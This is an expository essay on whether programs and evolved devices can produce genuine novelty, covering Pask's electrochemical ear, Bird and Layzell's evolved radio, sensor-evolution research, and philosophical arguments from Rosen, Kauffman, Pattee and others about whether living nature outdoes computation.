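On the first two features, the A's lie at opposite corners of a square and the B's at the other two corners, so no straight line separates them. The third feature separates them, but a program could also sort these four letters without a new sensor by checking whether the first two features are equal. The new sensor is necessary only when an A and a B have the same values for both features. Any calculation on those features then gives the same answer for both letters, unless it includes a random choice.

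A device can also get new information without growing a sensor. A Geiger counter turns radiation, which people can't sense, into clicks, which they can hear. A robot can push an object to find out how it moves, though this uses up some of the robot's own freedom of movement. Cariani thinks a machine could learn to build such instruments or choose such actions for itself. In 1998 he knew of only one kind of artificial device that had grown sensors of its own, and Pask had made it 40 years earlier.

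### Pask's electrochemical ear

Musicolour's only input came through the microphone and filters its designers had given it. Pask wanted a machine whose parts had no function until it started working. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a source that could supply only a limited current.

Threads of iron formed between the electrodes where the most current flowed. Each thread conducted better than the liquid around it, so it drew more current, while a thread without current tended to dissolve into the acidic solution. Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it. Each grew thin branches, most of which dissolved, leaving the one along the path of greatest current. Neighbouring unstable threads sometimes merged. If Pask changed the distribution of current and later restored it, the old network tended to grow back,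 and the longer it had been stable, the faster it regrew.

Stafford Beer, a management researcher who worked with Pask, recalled a night in 1956 or 1957 when they cut pieces out of the threads and watched the gaps close. They then wondered whether the network could adapt to something that had no meaning for it, such as sound. They connected one or more electrodes to a device that measured the network's electrical response, and rewarded responses to sound with more current. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask, watching the dish, told Beer, "It's growing an ear." The reward allowed more growth but did not specify its shape.

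Pask later reported a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. The training took about half a day. He also grew networks that detected magnetism and changes in acidity. He argued that in such a machine "the designer need not specify the set of possible entities".

If the reports are right, Pask's dish passes Cariani's test of emergence relative to a model. An observer who recorded only the currents at the electrodes would predict the dish's behaviour well at first, but would later have to record sound too.

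The evidence is thin, though. Bird and Di Paolo say that clear information about the experimental details is lacking, and they know of no independent replication. Bird and colleagues grew a copper thread on filter paper, but this shows only that a thread can grow, not that it can respond to sound. It is also unclear how the sound reached the threads. Beer and Pask reasoned that sound waves could affect the liquid directly. If they did, the threads became sensitive to vibration. But if a microphone's output went into the dish as an electrical signal, people had supplied the sound sensor and the dish had only come to respond to a current.

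### The search for an oscillator that found a radio

The second case is better documented. Paul Layzell built a board called the evolvable motherboard, with about 1,500 electronic switches that can connect plugged-in components in any combination. A computer could set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which the components were ten transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, which stores charge, but Layzell left capacitors out.

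A genetic algorithm designed the circuits. It treated each list of switch settings as a set of genes, tested a population of these lists, and produced the next generation by mixing and mutating them, favouring the best. The tests ran on the physical board, not in a simulation. Each circuit had five thousandths of a second to settle, then the computer took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second.

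Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance among transistors. In early trials that rewarded only oscillation, the search didn't get started, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz the score was

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 readings. The constant *k* converts frequency into volts, and the target frequency counted as 3. If the readings ranged from 18,000 to 20,000 and averaged 19,000, the frequency part of the score would be 0.00012 × 0.9 × 19,000, or about 2.05 out of 3. The formula does not depend on where the signal comes from.

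Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but were not oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

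A radio needs an aerial, and nobody had provided one, so the circuits used the printed metal tracks on the board, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The output voltage of many circuits that failed to oscillate also rose when a person's hand came near. The 2003 article by Bird and colleagues originally stated that "we" had achieved the aerial. The journal later printed a correction that attributed the aerial to the circuits and the error to the journal's own editing. The difference matters because a radio that the researchers had built would be no evidence for Cariani.

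Other circuits in Layzell's experiments also depended on things outside the intended design.

- Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth.
- Some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Loading the circuit again made it work, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.
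- Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell a 1,000 Hz tone from a 10,000 Hz one without any of the timing parts an engineer would use. The circuit seems to have relied on an electrical property of the chip, possibly unintended stores of charge. Tierra's creatures, by contrast, could affect one another only through the few channels in Ray's operating system.

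These circuits are fragile because they depend on particular conditions, and the radio failed at the task Layzell had set. It is also a sensor only in a limited sense. Selection kept it because it responded to radio waves, but nothing in the experiment depended on information the waves carried. Cariani's adaptive devices use what they sense to choose an action, whereas the radio only had to produce a varying output.

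### Would a simulation have found the radio?

Bird and Layzell argue that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct new sensors as natural evolution does. They think such a system must exist in the physical world, and its basic parts must have no fixed functions and be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. They argue that a simulation can't do the same because the programmer must specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and will include only stimuli that seem relevant. Evolution in the simulation is then limited to those stimuli. In the real world, they add, a disturbance becomes a stimulus only when some device responds to it, so no list of stimuli exists in advance.

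They simulated two of their own circuits, and only one simulation worked. The first was of an oscillator, and it did not oscillate even though they included all the unintended capacitance they expected on the board. They suspect that the programmable switches were important, but nobody could probe the circuitry inside them. The second was of the circuit that needed the oscilloscope, and it worked with the oscilloscope represented as a simple resistance.

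The successful simulation shows that computers can reproduce such effects if somebody knows what to include. But before the experiment, nobody would have treated the measuring instrument as part of the circuit. The same goes for the radio. Afterwards, a programmer could add a weak signal at the right frequency and a track that picks it up to a simulation, and a simulated search might well find the same solution. But the programmer would have supplied the radio waves, and the search would only have had to connect to them.

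A programmer could avoid listing stimuli by simulating the laws of electromagnetism and the whole laboratory, including the circuit board and the computers on the next bench. Radio waves would then follow from the currents in the simulated computers. Bird and Layzell's argument that the programmer must specify the possible interactions in advance is much weaker against such a simulation. The programmer would write only general laws and a starting state, and would know no more about which stimuli were useful than the experimenters did in the real laboratory.

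The simulation would take an enormous amount of computation, however. Suppose the room has a volume of 75 cubic metres and the programmer divides it into 75 billion millimetre cubes, which are about fine enough to represent the tracks. Light crosses a cube in about 3.3 trillionths of a second, and the simulation can't use longer steps than that. A test lasting seven thousandths of a second therefore takes about two billion steps, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ updates of a cube. A supercomputer making a billion billion updates a second would need almost three minutes for each circuit, even without simulating the physics inside the transistors. Engineers could simplify the calculation in many ways, but most involve deciding which effects to ignore, and the experiment was valuable because of effects that nobody would have thought to keep.

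So Bird and Layzell have a strong case that simulating the radio's discovery would have been impractical, as they say elsewhere in the same paper, but not that it would have been impossible in principle. In a later article, they and their colleagues are more careful and describe the question of whether pure computation can generate new primitives as undecided and controversial.

### Physics or an unlisted environment?

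Being physical isn't enough to produce new sensors. An ordinary computer chip is as physical as the evolvable motherboard, but it is restricted to two voltage levels, which removes most of the room's influence. Bird and Layzell's second and third conditions exist because of devices like this.

Having many possible states is not enough for a material either. Before the night of the ear, Beer had tried to build controllers out of living things. He fed iron filings to water fleas so he could influence them with magnets, but uneaten filings built up in the tank and disrupted the colony. Millions of single-celled *Euglena* in a tank offered immense variety, but they tended to lie still. He also kept whole pond ecosystems, but their responses were too ambiguous to use. Pask's dish did better because its output could affect its own supply of current, so changes that earned a reward could grow.

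A thought experiment with two programmers helps show what physics contributes. The first writes a simulated laboratory that includes a radio transmitter and gives it to the second without mentioning the transmitter. The second runs a search for an oscillator, and the search produces a radio. The first programmer can predict everything without adding a category, but the second programmer's model of the circuits fails until it includes radio waves, just as the model of the small window in the Game of Life failed when a glider arrived from outside.

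Everyone in Layzell's laboratory was in the second programmer's position, because no one had a complete list of what was in the room, and it could contain things no one had thought of. The gain therefore came from an environment richer than the designer's description of it, and from parts flexible enough to respond to that environment. Physical devices already have such an environment, while a programmer has to build one or connect the program to one that exists.

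Even so, the two devices gained only one new kind of sensitivity at a time. Neither the radio nor the iron threads became part of a larger structure with abilities of its own, as a further level of organisation would require. The experimenters also still controlled the rewards.

### Recent work on evolving sensors

Few researchers have followed Pask and Thompson. Braccini (2025), in *Metasensor*, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of changing a sensor's physical material. Most work on "sensor evolution" instead lets an algorithm choose the number, type, range and position of sensors from a set that the designer supplies, which is combinatoric novelty by Cariani's standard. One such study got its best robots when both the controller and the sensors could change, and the robots ended up with fewer sensors than they could have had, although nothing penalised extra ones. Fewer projects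 change the hardware itself. In one, a robot squeezes out thermoplastic adhesive to reshape the tool at the end of its arm, but Braccini considers the process expensive and hard to generalise.

Braccini proposes adding a layer, the metasensor, between the world and an existing robot. The metasensor has its own sensors, interprets their readings, and sends the robot signals that the robot can already detect. This changes what the robot does without altering its program.

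To test the idea, Braccini simulated a robot that steers away from light, in an arena where red areas cover about a third of the floor. The metasensor had four ground sensors that detected red, and could shine light on the robot's two light sensors to turn it away. With hand-written rules, the robot spent an average of 77.9 steps on red over ten simulations. Braccini then replaced the rules with a small neural network and used a genetic algorithm to set its connection strengths. Over 30 runs, the robots spent a median of 53.5 steps out of 1,000 on red. A robot wandering evenly over the arena would spend about 333.

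The metasensor clearly changed the robot's behaviour, but the experiment didn't evolve a sensor in Cariani's sense. Braccini chose the ground sensors, set them to detect red, and supplied the light that connects the two machines. The algorithm changed only how readings led to signals, so the combined system is adaptive in control.

Braccini suggests using more general sensors, such as one that responds to electric fields from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz. A designer could install it without knowing which signals in that range would be useful, much as Layzell didn't know that his board would pick up signals from computers. The sensor's range would still be fixed, so the robot could find a new use for radio waves but could not start detecting sound. In *Wetware network-based AI*, Damiano, Fleres and colleagues propose building autonomous cognitive agents from synthetic chemical networks, which is closer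 to Pask's dish.

An earlier version of the metasensor paper, *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024), ends by suggesting building the device in hardware to find out whether a robot can get beyond combinatoric novelty, as Braccini thinks Thompson's circuits did. The 2025 experiment ran entirely in simulation, so it could not answer that question.

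## Does living nature do more than a program could?

The radio that evolved on Layzell's board obeyed the laws of electromagnetism, and proteins fold according to laws that no cell can change. If fixed rules prevent a program from producing anything new, fixed laws should also prevent nature from doing so, and bacteria, eyes and minds would be no more novel than gliders, a conclusion few people accept. Anyone who rejects it but keeps the fixed-rules argument has to say what living things have that programs lack.

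### The fixed-rules argument applied to physics

Each premise about programs has a counterpart in physics.

| Premise | In the Game of Life | In nature |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fixed stock of primitives | Live and dead squares | The kinds of particle and field |
| Rules settle what comes next | Conway's rule | The laws of motion, which in quantum physics settle the odds |
| Every microstate is an arrangement of the stock | Every grid consists of live and dead squares | Every animal consists of the same few kinds of particle |
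| Macrostates add nothing to microstates | The squares show whether there is a glider | The positions of its molecules show whether a heart is beating |

Under the fifth premise, that a new level needs new primitives, life never added a level, because no organism contains a kind of particle that rocks and seawater lack. Quantum chance doesn't change this, since it only selects among arrangements of existing primitives, as a coin-tossing program does. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues propose that a system's dependence on unrepeatable randomness is a sign of lifelike behaviour, but a program wired to a Geiger counter could in principle meet that condition.

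### Can physics do what no Turing machine can?

The objection would be weaker if nature could do things that no program can reproduce. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't exclude this, because it is about procedures that a person could follow mechanically. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine can't. In *Hypercomputation* (2002), Ord complains that many writers present the ordinary thesis as if it covered all machines.

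The two theses need different evidence. *Practical intractability* (2012) supports the ordinary one by noting that a Turing machine can compute every function for which people have found a mechanical method. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* objects that this has no bearing on what physical systems can do. The physicist Michael Nielsen described quantum measurements that would yield uncomputable answers if somebody could carry them out. He concluded that some of them must be impossible because the Church–Turing thesis is so well established. But the evidence that established the thesis comes from the study of procedures, so it can't be used to rule out measurements.

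Better evidence for the physical thesis comes from computational physics, which has successfully simulated many physical systems. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions this record and a proposal to make the thesis an axiom of physics, much as repeated failures to build perpetual motion machines led to the second law of thermodynamics. The record may be biased, though. In *Emergence and Computability*, Boschetti and Gray point out that the claim that all known physical laws are computable is partly a tautology, because physicists look for laws they can calculate with.

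Proposals for devices that would beat Turing machines have run into physical obstacles. *Practical intractability* argues that any precise proposal for such a device requires something that current physical theories rule out. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports a result by Vergis and colleagues that finite analogue computers can't compute anything that digital ones can't, and noise limits analogue machines further.

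No finite set of tests could prove that a box can tell whether any program halts. Running a program can confirm the answer "halts" but never "runs for ever", and an ordinary program with the answers stored in a table could give any finite set of correct answers. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that ordinary machines have the same problem, since nobody can check in finite time that one is right about every input. There could still be good reason to trust the box. If it had declared in 1990 that Conway's Fermat pattern would run for ever, the 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have confirmed it, and a long series of such successes would be hard to explain unless the box worked.

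The physical thesis is therefore well supported but unproved, and evidence could count against it. But disproving it wouldn't answer the objection. A version of Life with numbered squares could have an extra rule that square *n* also comes alive if program *n* halts. No Turing machine could run this world, yet it would contain only live and dead squares, and its rules would still determine each next grid. All the premises would hold, because none of them is about computability. An uncomputable law could escape the log *t* bound on complexity, but it would still be a fixed law acting on a fixed stock.

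### Organisms that repair their own repairers

Robert Rosen, whose idea of emergence Cariani adopted, held that organisms are not machines. His reasoning starts from the fact that parts wear out. Suppose an enzyme, *f*, turns food into useful products. When *f* wears out, the cell needs something, Φ, that makes a new *f*. But Φ wears out too, so it needs a repairer, which needs another, and so on. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) explains that the only way to avoid an endless series is for the network as a whole to repair its repairers. In Rosen's scheme, one of the products that *f* makes produces new Φ, which in turn makes new *f*.

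Rosen described organisms as "closed to efficient causation", using Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings a thing about. He meant that organisms take in food from outside, but everything that does the making comes from within, whereas he thought a machine always depends on an outside maker. According to *Integral Biomathics*, he concluded that living systems cannot exist in computational worlds.

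Critics have disputed Rosen's argument on several grounds. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the closing link, by which a product replaces Φ, doesn't follow from the rest of the scheme, and proposes treating it as a postulate about living things. *Integral Biomathics* describes critics who judged Rosen's central proof wrong because the machines it covers don't match realistic artificial life. *Closing the Loop* (2024) cites Korbak's view that Rosen's systems are general enough to include computational models. Rosen never worked out an example in chemical notation, which makes the scheme hard to compare with a real cell.

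Programs can contain similar loops. In Görnerup and Crutchfield's soup, machines B and C produce each other and nothing else, so each has its maker inside the set. A defender of Rosen could reply that a routine outside the soup combines the machines. But a cell doesn't make the physical laws by which its molecules react, either. If the routine counts as an outside maker, so do those laws, and then no organism is closed.

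Rosen's view would be testable if it implied that every computer model of a bacterium, however detailed, must go wrong somewhere. But an experimenter can't tell from his loop of three components, each made by another, where to look for the error.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness depends on the physical organisation and metabolism of living things, and that whether a system is computing depends partly on how an observer divides it into states. They cite the philosopher John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Their argument may show that a simulated animal wouldn't be conscious, but it doesn't identify an outward difference to test for. It also has little bearing on gliders, which aren't simulations of anything.

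### Can anybody list the uses of a screwdriver?

Physicists usually begin by listing all of a system's variables. For a planet these are its position and velocity, and every orbit is a path through the space of their possible values, called a phase space. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can list all the variables for evolution, because evolution keeps changing which ones matter.

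Longo and colleagues give the example of the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and the resulting sac of air and water could take on this new function. The bladder then gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. Longo and colleagues say that it "enabled" their evolution without causing it. They also think nobody could list every such change of function that might happen to humans in the next three million years. They accept that physics can explain how a heart works once it exists, but deny that any law entails that hearts would evolve.

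Longo and colleagues argue that in living nature the kinds of variables are unknown in advance, not just their number. An unknown number alone isn't enough for their argument. A gas in an open container may gain particles, each of which adds six variables, but physicists know in advance what kind of variables these will be. Longo and colleagues also stress that nature can never try everything, since there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long, far more than the universe could have made. But a Life grid of 30 by 30 squares has about 10²⁷¹ microstates, so programs can't try everything either.

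The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the example of a screwdriver to argue that living nature does more than a program could. *A third transition in science?* (2023), which he wrote with Andrea Roli, lists some of a screwdriver's uses, including turning screws, opening a can of paint, wedging a door, and spearing fish, or renting out the spear for 5% of the catch. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman reasons that because the number of uses is indefinite and they have no natural order, no algorithm can list them all or, in general, find a new one. His *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) goes further and calls the number infinite.

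The inference doesn't work, because a collection can be infinite and have no natural order and still be listed. A computer can print every string of letters, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Any use that somebody could describe in writing, including the fish spear, will eventually appear. The list will also contain much nonsense, and nobody knows a procedure that would pick out the genuine uses. Similarly, a list of all finite Life patterns includes every computer that anyone could build from gliders but doesn't mark which patterns work.

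Kauffman could reply that an object has a use only in relation to an organism and its surroundings, so nobody can recognise the use before both exist. That is plausible, but it also applies to programs. For example, Tierra's search rule became a way to exploit neighbours only once there were neighbours with the right code.

A second version of the argument appeals to set theory's axiom of extensionality, which holds that two sets are equal exactly when they have the same members. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) argues that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver or an engine block, so nobody can prove whether the two sets of uses are the same, and set theory therefore doesn't apply to them. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, conclude that no theory based on sets can deduce how life will evolve. But the axiom defines what it means for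 sets to be equal and doesn't require anybody to be able to check. Mathematicians treat the inputs on which a program halts as a set, even though no general method can tell whether two programs halt on the same inputs. The 2023 article itself describes the argument as a conceptual demonstration, not a mathematical proof.

*Biocosmology* (2022) more cautiously describes writing predictive laws for the biosphere as at least a "pragmatic impossibility" and attributes the claim of impossibility in principle to others. The practical claim is testable, because it would be weakened if biologists regularly predicted future organs and their functions. It is harder to see what could support the claim of impossibility in principle, because a biosphere that was merely too complicated to predict would surprise people just as often.

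Researchers can also model how a set of possibilities grows without knowing what will be added to it. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes a walker moving over a network that gains new points whenever the walker reaches a point for the first time. The paper derives three quantitative predictions about how novelties appear. The points have no content, so the model describes how fast novelties appear but not what they are.

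### A formal version of Kauffman's claim

In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) tests the claim mathematically. He keeps the set of microstates fixed and treats a large-scale variable as a way of sorting them into groups. He then separates the question of whether someone can specify in advance every variable that might be needed from the question of whether they can tell which of those variables will become relevant.

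In a finite system with known deterministic rules, a complete search could in principle show which variables ever matter, because there are only finitely many ways to group the system's microstates and every run eventually repeats. The search might take far more computing than is physically possible.

No procedure can list every way of sorting infinitely many microstates, but most of those groupings would mean nothing to a physicist. Palessandro therefore considers only the variables that an observer needs to predict a chosen quantity, and he shows that a complete list of them can exist.

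He then compares two models with the same microstates, the same list of variables and the same test of relevance. Suppose, for example, that an endless row of numbered switches can affect one lamp, and an observer wants to predict the lamp's state. In the first model, a mechanism connects the switches to the lamp one after another, so the relevant variable keeps changing, but in a known order. In the second, the mechanism runs all possible programs a little at a time and connects switch *n* when program *n* halts. The observer can work out which switch matters at any given moment, but has no general method for determining whether a given switch will ever matter, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

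Fixed rules and a fixed set of microstates can therefore produce a future whose variables nobody can fully state in advance. This supports Kauffman's distinction between not knowing what will happen and not knowing which variables will describe it. But it doesn't show that the distinction separates life from programs, because Palessandro's second model is a program with unlimited memory. The strict result also doesn't apply to a biosphere with finitely many distinguishable states.

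### Matter that makes its own rules

The physicist Howard Pattee looked for the difference in where rules come from. Pattee (1969), in *Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies*, distinguishes natural hierarchies, whose elements produce their own rules, from hierarchies designed by an outside authority, such as a watch. The members of a society, for example, make laws that bind each member. The parts of both kinds obey physics, so taking a cell apart reveals no motion that breaks a physical law. But this doesn't explain how the cell's rules arose. Pattee asks how they could, without contradiction, apply to particles whose movements the laws of physics already determined.

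He suggests that the higher rules act on a record of the particles' motions that the system itself stores and reads. His examples come from chemistry.

- In a perfect salt crystal, each new ion sticks to a site of opposite charge. The ion's position is the only trace of the event, so the record is the same thing as the event.
- Some crystals have a fault called a screw dislocation, a spiral misalignment that makes them grow much faster. The growing surface keeps reproducing the fault long after the atoms that started it lie buried. Pattee sees a stronger case for control here, because a record of past growth guides later growth.
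- A chain molecule might fold up and speed up the joining of one type of unit. The resulting chains record this preference, but they have no further effect.

For control to last, each product must in turn guide other reactions, and the series must not branch endlessly. Pattee did not settle how this started.

Pattee's criterion distinguishes cells from the programs described here. In the bff soup, nobody designed the replicators, but researchers supplied the language that gives each byte its effect. In von Neumann's grid, the machinery that reads the tape is itself a pattern of squares that each copy rebuilds, but von Neumann designed it. Cells build the molecular machines that read their genes, and nobody designed those machines. An experimenter could check whether reading machinery ever arises in a program from parts that nobody arranged, and Pattee gives no reason why every program must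 fail this test.

### Emergence beyond Turing machines

Fabio Boschetti and Randall Gray, modellers at the Australian research agency CSIRO, conjecture that some emergence in nature is uncomputable. They argue in *A Turing test for emergence* that a program can only transform the information in its code and input, so it can't generate a new causal law. They think it follows that either new causal laws never arise and people only think they do, or these laws arise through natural processes that no algorithm can carry out.

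Boschetti and Gray count something as a cause if people can use it to control what happens. You can get a friend to play music by asking, without knowing anything about the friend's cells. They think gliders in Conway's Game of Life lack this power because a person could control them only by rewriting the program. But a player can stop a glider by placing a pattern called an eater in its path, and builders direct streams of gliders to form logic gates, all without changing the game's rule. Boschetti and Gray accept that people could reasonably disagree about a similar case, in which simulated birds fly round an obstacle. They suggest a "Turing test for emergence", in which a person judges whether a system seems to have causal power of its own, but they don't seriously propose running it.

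Their other paper, *Emergence and Computability*, describes a mathematical theory with the basic laws of physics added as axioms. By Kurt Gödel's theorem, any such theory that is consistent and includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Some of these truths might be physical laws, which would seem new and independent to scientists because nobody could derive them from the basic laws, even though the basic laws would determine them.

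Some truths about programs are also unprovable. For any reliable theory, there are Life patterns that never settle down, but the theory can't prove that they don't. A person watching one on a computer would find the same kind of underivable regularity that Boschetti and Gray describe. Their thought experiment therefore doesn't require nature to be uncomputable, and it undermines their corollary that computer simulations can't be used to study such emergence.

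Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann showed that agents that run indefinitely, take in endless input and change their own programs can compute things an ordinary Turing machine cannot. The extra power has to come from outside the agent. If the surroundings also follow computable rules, the agent and its surroundings together are just a larger program.

Boschetti and Gray admit they can't prove their conjecture. They add that standard experiments might never detect uncomputable emergence, because a repeatable experiment is a kind of algorithm. If so, scientists can't use the conjecture to tell nature from a program.

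### Evolution as a series of oracles

Turing also imagined a machine with an "oracle", a black box that answers every instance of some undecidable problem in one step. An oracle for the halting problem would let a machine decide whether any ordinary program halts. But the argument about program D applies again, so no machine with this oracle can decide the halting problem for all machines that have it. That takes a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle have a halting problem that they can't decide either, and so on without end.

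In *Biological arrow of time*, Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) use this series to interpret the growth of complexity in evolution, including the change from single cells to multicellular organisms. They describe a cycle of four steps.

1. Parts interact and form a larger pattern that no part describes. Ants, for example, create a short path to food by following and adding to scent trails. Reproducing the path would require reproducing the whole field of scent.
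2. The parts acquire a compressed description of some useful pattern.
3. The system uses this description to rebuild itself, as organisms use their genes. But some possible forms have no description in the existing code.
4. The conflict between what the code can describe and what the environment allows leads to a wider range of possibilities, sometimes with a new code. New patterns then form without a description, and the cycle restarts.

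A richer code isn't an oracle, however. A code of three-letter words in a four-letter alphabet has 64 words, and lengthening the words to four letters gives 256. The longer code can describe more, but an ordinary program can list the words of both codes and simulate the change from one to the other without answering an undecidable question. Prokopenko and colleagues acknowledge that they offer "a kind of semantics" and not a mechanism, and that oracles needn't exist in organisms. Their account therefore doesn't give a way to distinguish nature from a program. Scientists can check whether a system contains a compressed description of its own larger pattern, but they can do that in a program as well as in a cell.

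### Equally real or equally relative

The deflationary answer to the objection is that novelty has the same status in nature and in programs. An observer who knew the laws of physics and could follow every particle could predict a cell without any further categories, just as an observer who records every square can predict the Game of Life without them. A biologist can't follow every particle, and so needs categories such as "parasite" and "swim bladder", which would have been useless before parasites and swim bladders existed. Similarly, a researcher who watches only the larger patterns in Tierra has to add the category "parasite" partway through the run.

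Neither parasite counts as new under the strict standard, and both do under the lenient one. As with Cariani's test, the two parasites seem to differ only when the program's observer has full access and the animal's observer doesn't. Cariani can consistently say that both are new relative to some observers and not to others, and Emmeche and colleagues can consistently count both as real.

One remaining difference between nature and a program is how much people know about their rules. The author of a program has its complete rules, but nobody has the complete laws of physics, so nature may contain primitives that physicists haven't found. Discovering one wouldn't show that it had just come into being.

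Systems that follow fixed rules can produce different results. "All Life" and the Game of Life both have fixed rules and two kinds of square, but "All Life" fills the grid permanently, while the Game of Life produces gliders, guns and computers. Similarly, the laws of chemistry led to cells with nuclei and to animals, while Tierra's rules led to parasites and then mostly to simpler programs. The fixed-rules argument can't explain this difference because it applies equally to chemistry and Tierra.
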